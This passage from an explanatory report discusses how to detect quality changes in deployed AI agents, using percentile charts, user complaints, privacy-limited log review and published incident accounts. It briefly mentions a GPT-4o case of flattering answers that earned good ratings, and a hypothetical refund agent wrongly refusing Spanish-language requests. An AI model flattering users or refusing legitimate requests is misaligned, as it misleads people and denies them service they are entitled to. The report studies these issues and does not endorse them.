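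For the refund agent, the equivalent would be to chart the median, 95th and 99th percentiles of tool calls, waiting time and messages per claim. If only the median were charted, a new version that settles most claims slightly faster but sends a few customers through twenty messages could look like an improvement.

### User complaints as a signal

Complaints played a central part in both Anthropic investigations. Anthropic credits the people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with ultimately allowing it to find and fix the 2026 faults. But complaints are noisy, and they are better at showing that something has changed than at showing what. The complaint that usage limits run out too fast has had at least four different causes:

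- GPT-5.6 Sol did more work per task.
- Claude Code's deletion of old reasoning prevented it from reusing stored computation.
- OpenAI traced some reports about Codex to its fraud-prevention system, which was wrongly restricting certain accounts. It found no broader degradation.
- In November 2026, as Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, reports, OpenAI corrected a meter that had charged too little for some requests to its GPT-6.2 models. Limits then arrived sooner.

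In the last two cases, the agent's decision policy may not have changed. Users can't easily tell these causes apart. In a forum thread, *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, one customer switched back to the old GPT-5.5 model and reported that tasks which used to take 4–5% of a five-hour allowance now took 9–12%. Another reported that limits drained about four times as fast at the same setting and suggested several possible causes, including prompt caching and a billing error.

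In June 2026, Towards AI's *TAI #205* mentioned a GPT-5.5 degradation incident and other reliability problems, yet some experienced users were finding Codex better at planning and debugging. The complaints and the praise could both have been accurate if the agent had improved on some tasks and declined on others.

A total count of complaints, like any population-level metric, can hide a problem in one slice. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refund requests a month and normally gets complaints about 100 of them, or 1%. The agent then wrongly refuses 60 more Spanish requests than usual, and a fifth of those customers complain. Total complaints rise to 112, an increase close to the normal monthly variation of about 10. But complaints about Spanish requests rise from about 2 to 14, which is easy to notice. Sorting complaints by slice can reveal such a problem quickly, even without labels, if the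 affected customers know where to complain.

Complaints are also a biased sample, because some users are more likely than others to notice and report a problem. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers who work with the agent for hours, remember how it behaved last week and can post their logs. A customer who asks for one refund a year has nothing to compare a refusal with, and customers who receive money they are not owed will rarely report it. Favorable feedback was biased in the GPT-4o case, where people gave good ratings to answers that flattered them. Public discussion can also prompt more complaints whether or not the agent has become worse.

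In automated use, there may be nobody to complain about a drop in quality. InfoQ quotes a user who observed that such a drop is obvious in conversation but can go unnoticed in an automated pipeline until three tasks later. An agent that approves refunds overnight is closer to the automated pipeline.

In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), published in October 2025, Tibo Sottiaux reported the results of an investigation into complaints about Codex. The team found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. It blamed a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behavior, some of which new features had encouraged.

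At least one fault remained. Fitch, a user, writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a security change released on October 1 altered the settings Codex passed to the programs it ran, so a command could behave differently for the agent than for its user. The problem produced no obvious error message and appeared only in the public version and on some computers. Fitch reported the cause, with instructions for reproducing it, on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release. This is Fitch's own account, but it suggests that an investigation can find several real causes and still miss another.

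### Privacy limits on reading logs

The most direct way to check a complaint is to read the conversation, but providers often cannot do so freely. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may see users' interactions with Claude, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025 these restrictions protected users' privacy but kept engineers from examining the cases they needed to reproduce the faults.

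The restriction also limits what engineers can learn. If they read mainly conversations that users reported, they see mostly apparent failures, so they cannot tell how common a failure is or whether it also happens in unreported conversations. For that, they also need a random sample of conversations from users who have agreed to have them read.

Some checks do not require anyone to read a conversation. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters in the output to its release process. A provider could also have software count how often an agent repeats a tool call or edits a file before reading it, and report only the totals for each server and version. Such counts would still need a minimum group size to protect individual customers.

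The shop can usually read its own refund cases, subject to privacy law and its promises to customers, but it may not know when its provider changed the model, the servers or the default settings. The provider knows those dates but has limited access to the cases, so neither has all the information needed to explain a change. Public dashboards do little to help. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for GPT 5.5 in Codex*, a page on its status site, carries a notice that availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's experience may differ.

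### How far to trust the companies' accounts

These reports are the most direct evidence that changes in deployed systems can escape good monitoring. They concern real users and give dates, causes and mistakes that the companies had reasons to keep quiet about. But the companies chose what to publish, and none of the three main accounts includes the evaluation scores from before and during the decline. Outsiders therefore cannot check how stable those scores were, or whether a better statistical test on the same data would have detected the problem.

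Companies' statements about motives are even harder to verify. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. The lower reasoning effort is consistent with this if "model" means only the weights, but Claude Code's default behavior did become less capable, and the company expected a slight decline. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that clearing old reasoning was meant to save money. Anthropic says the reasons were shorter waits and lower costs for users, and nothing published settles the question.

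The published cases are also a selected sample, because they became known after many people noticed a problem and a company found its cause. There is no count of the changes that did no harm, or of the harmful ones that nobody traced, so we cannot use the reports to estimate how often monitoring fails. The reports probably also make detection look faster than it is. The main incidents lasted between a few days and six weeks, but that range excludes faults that nobody has found yet.
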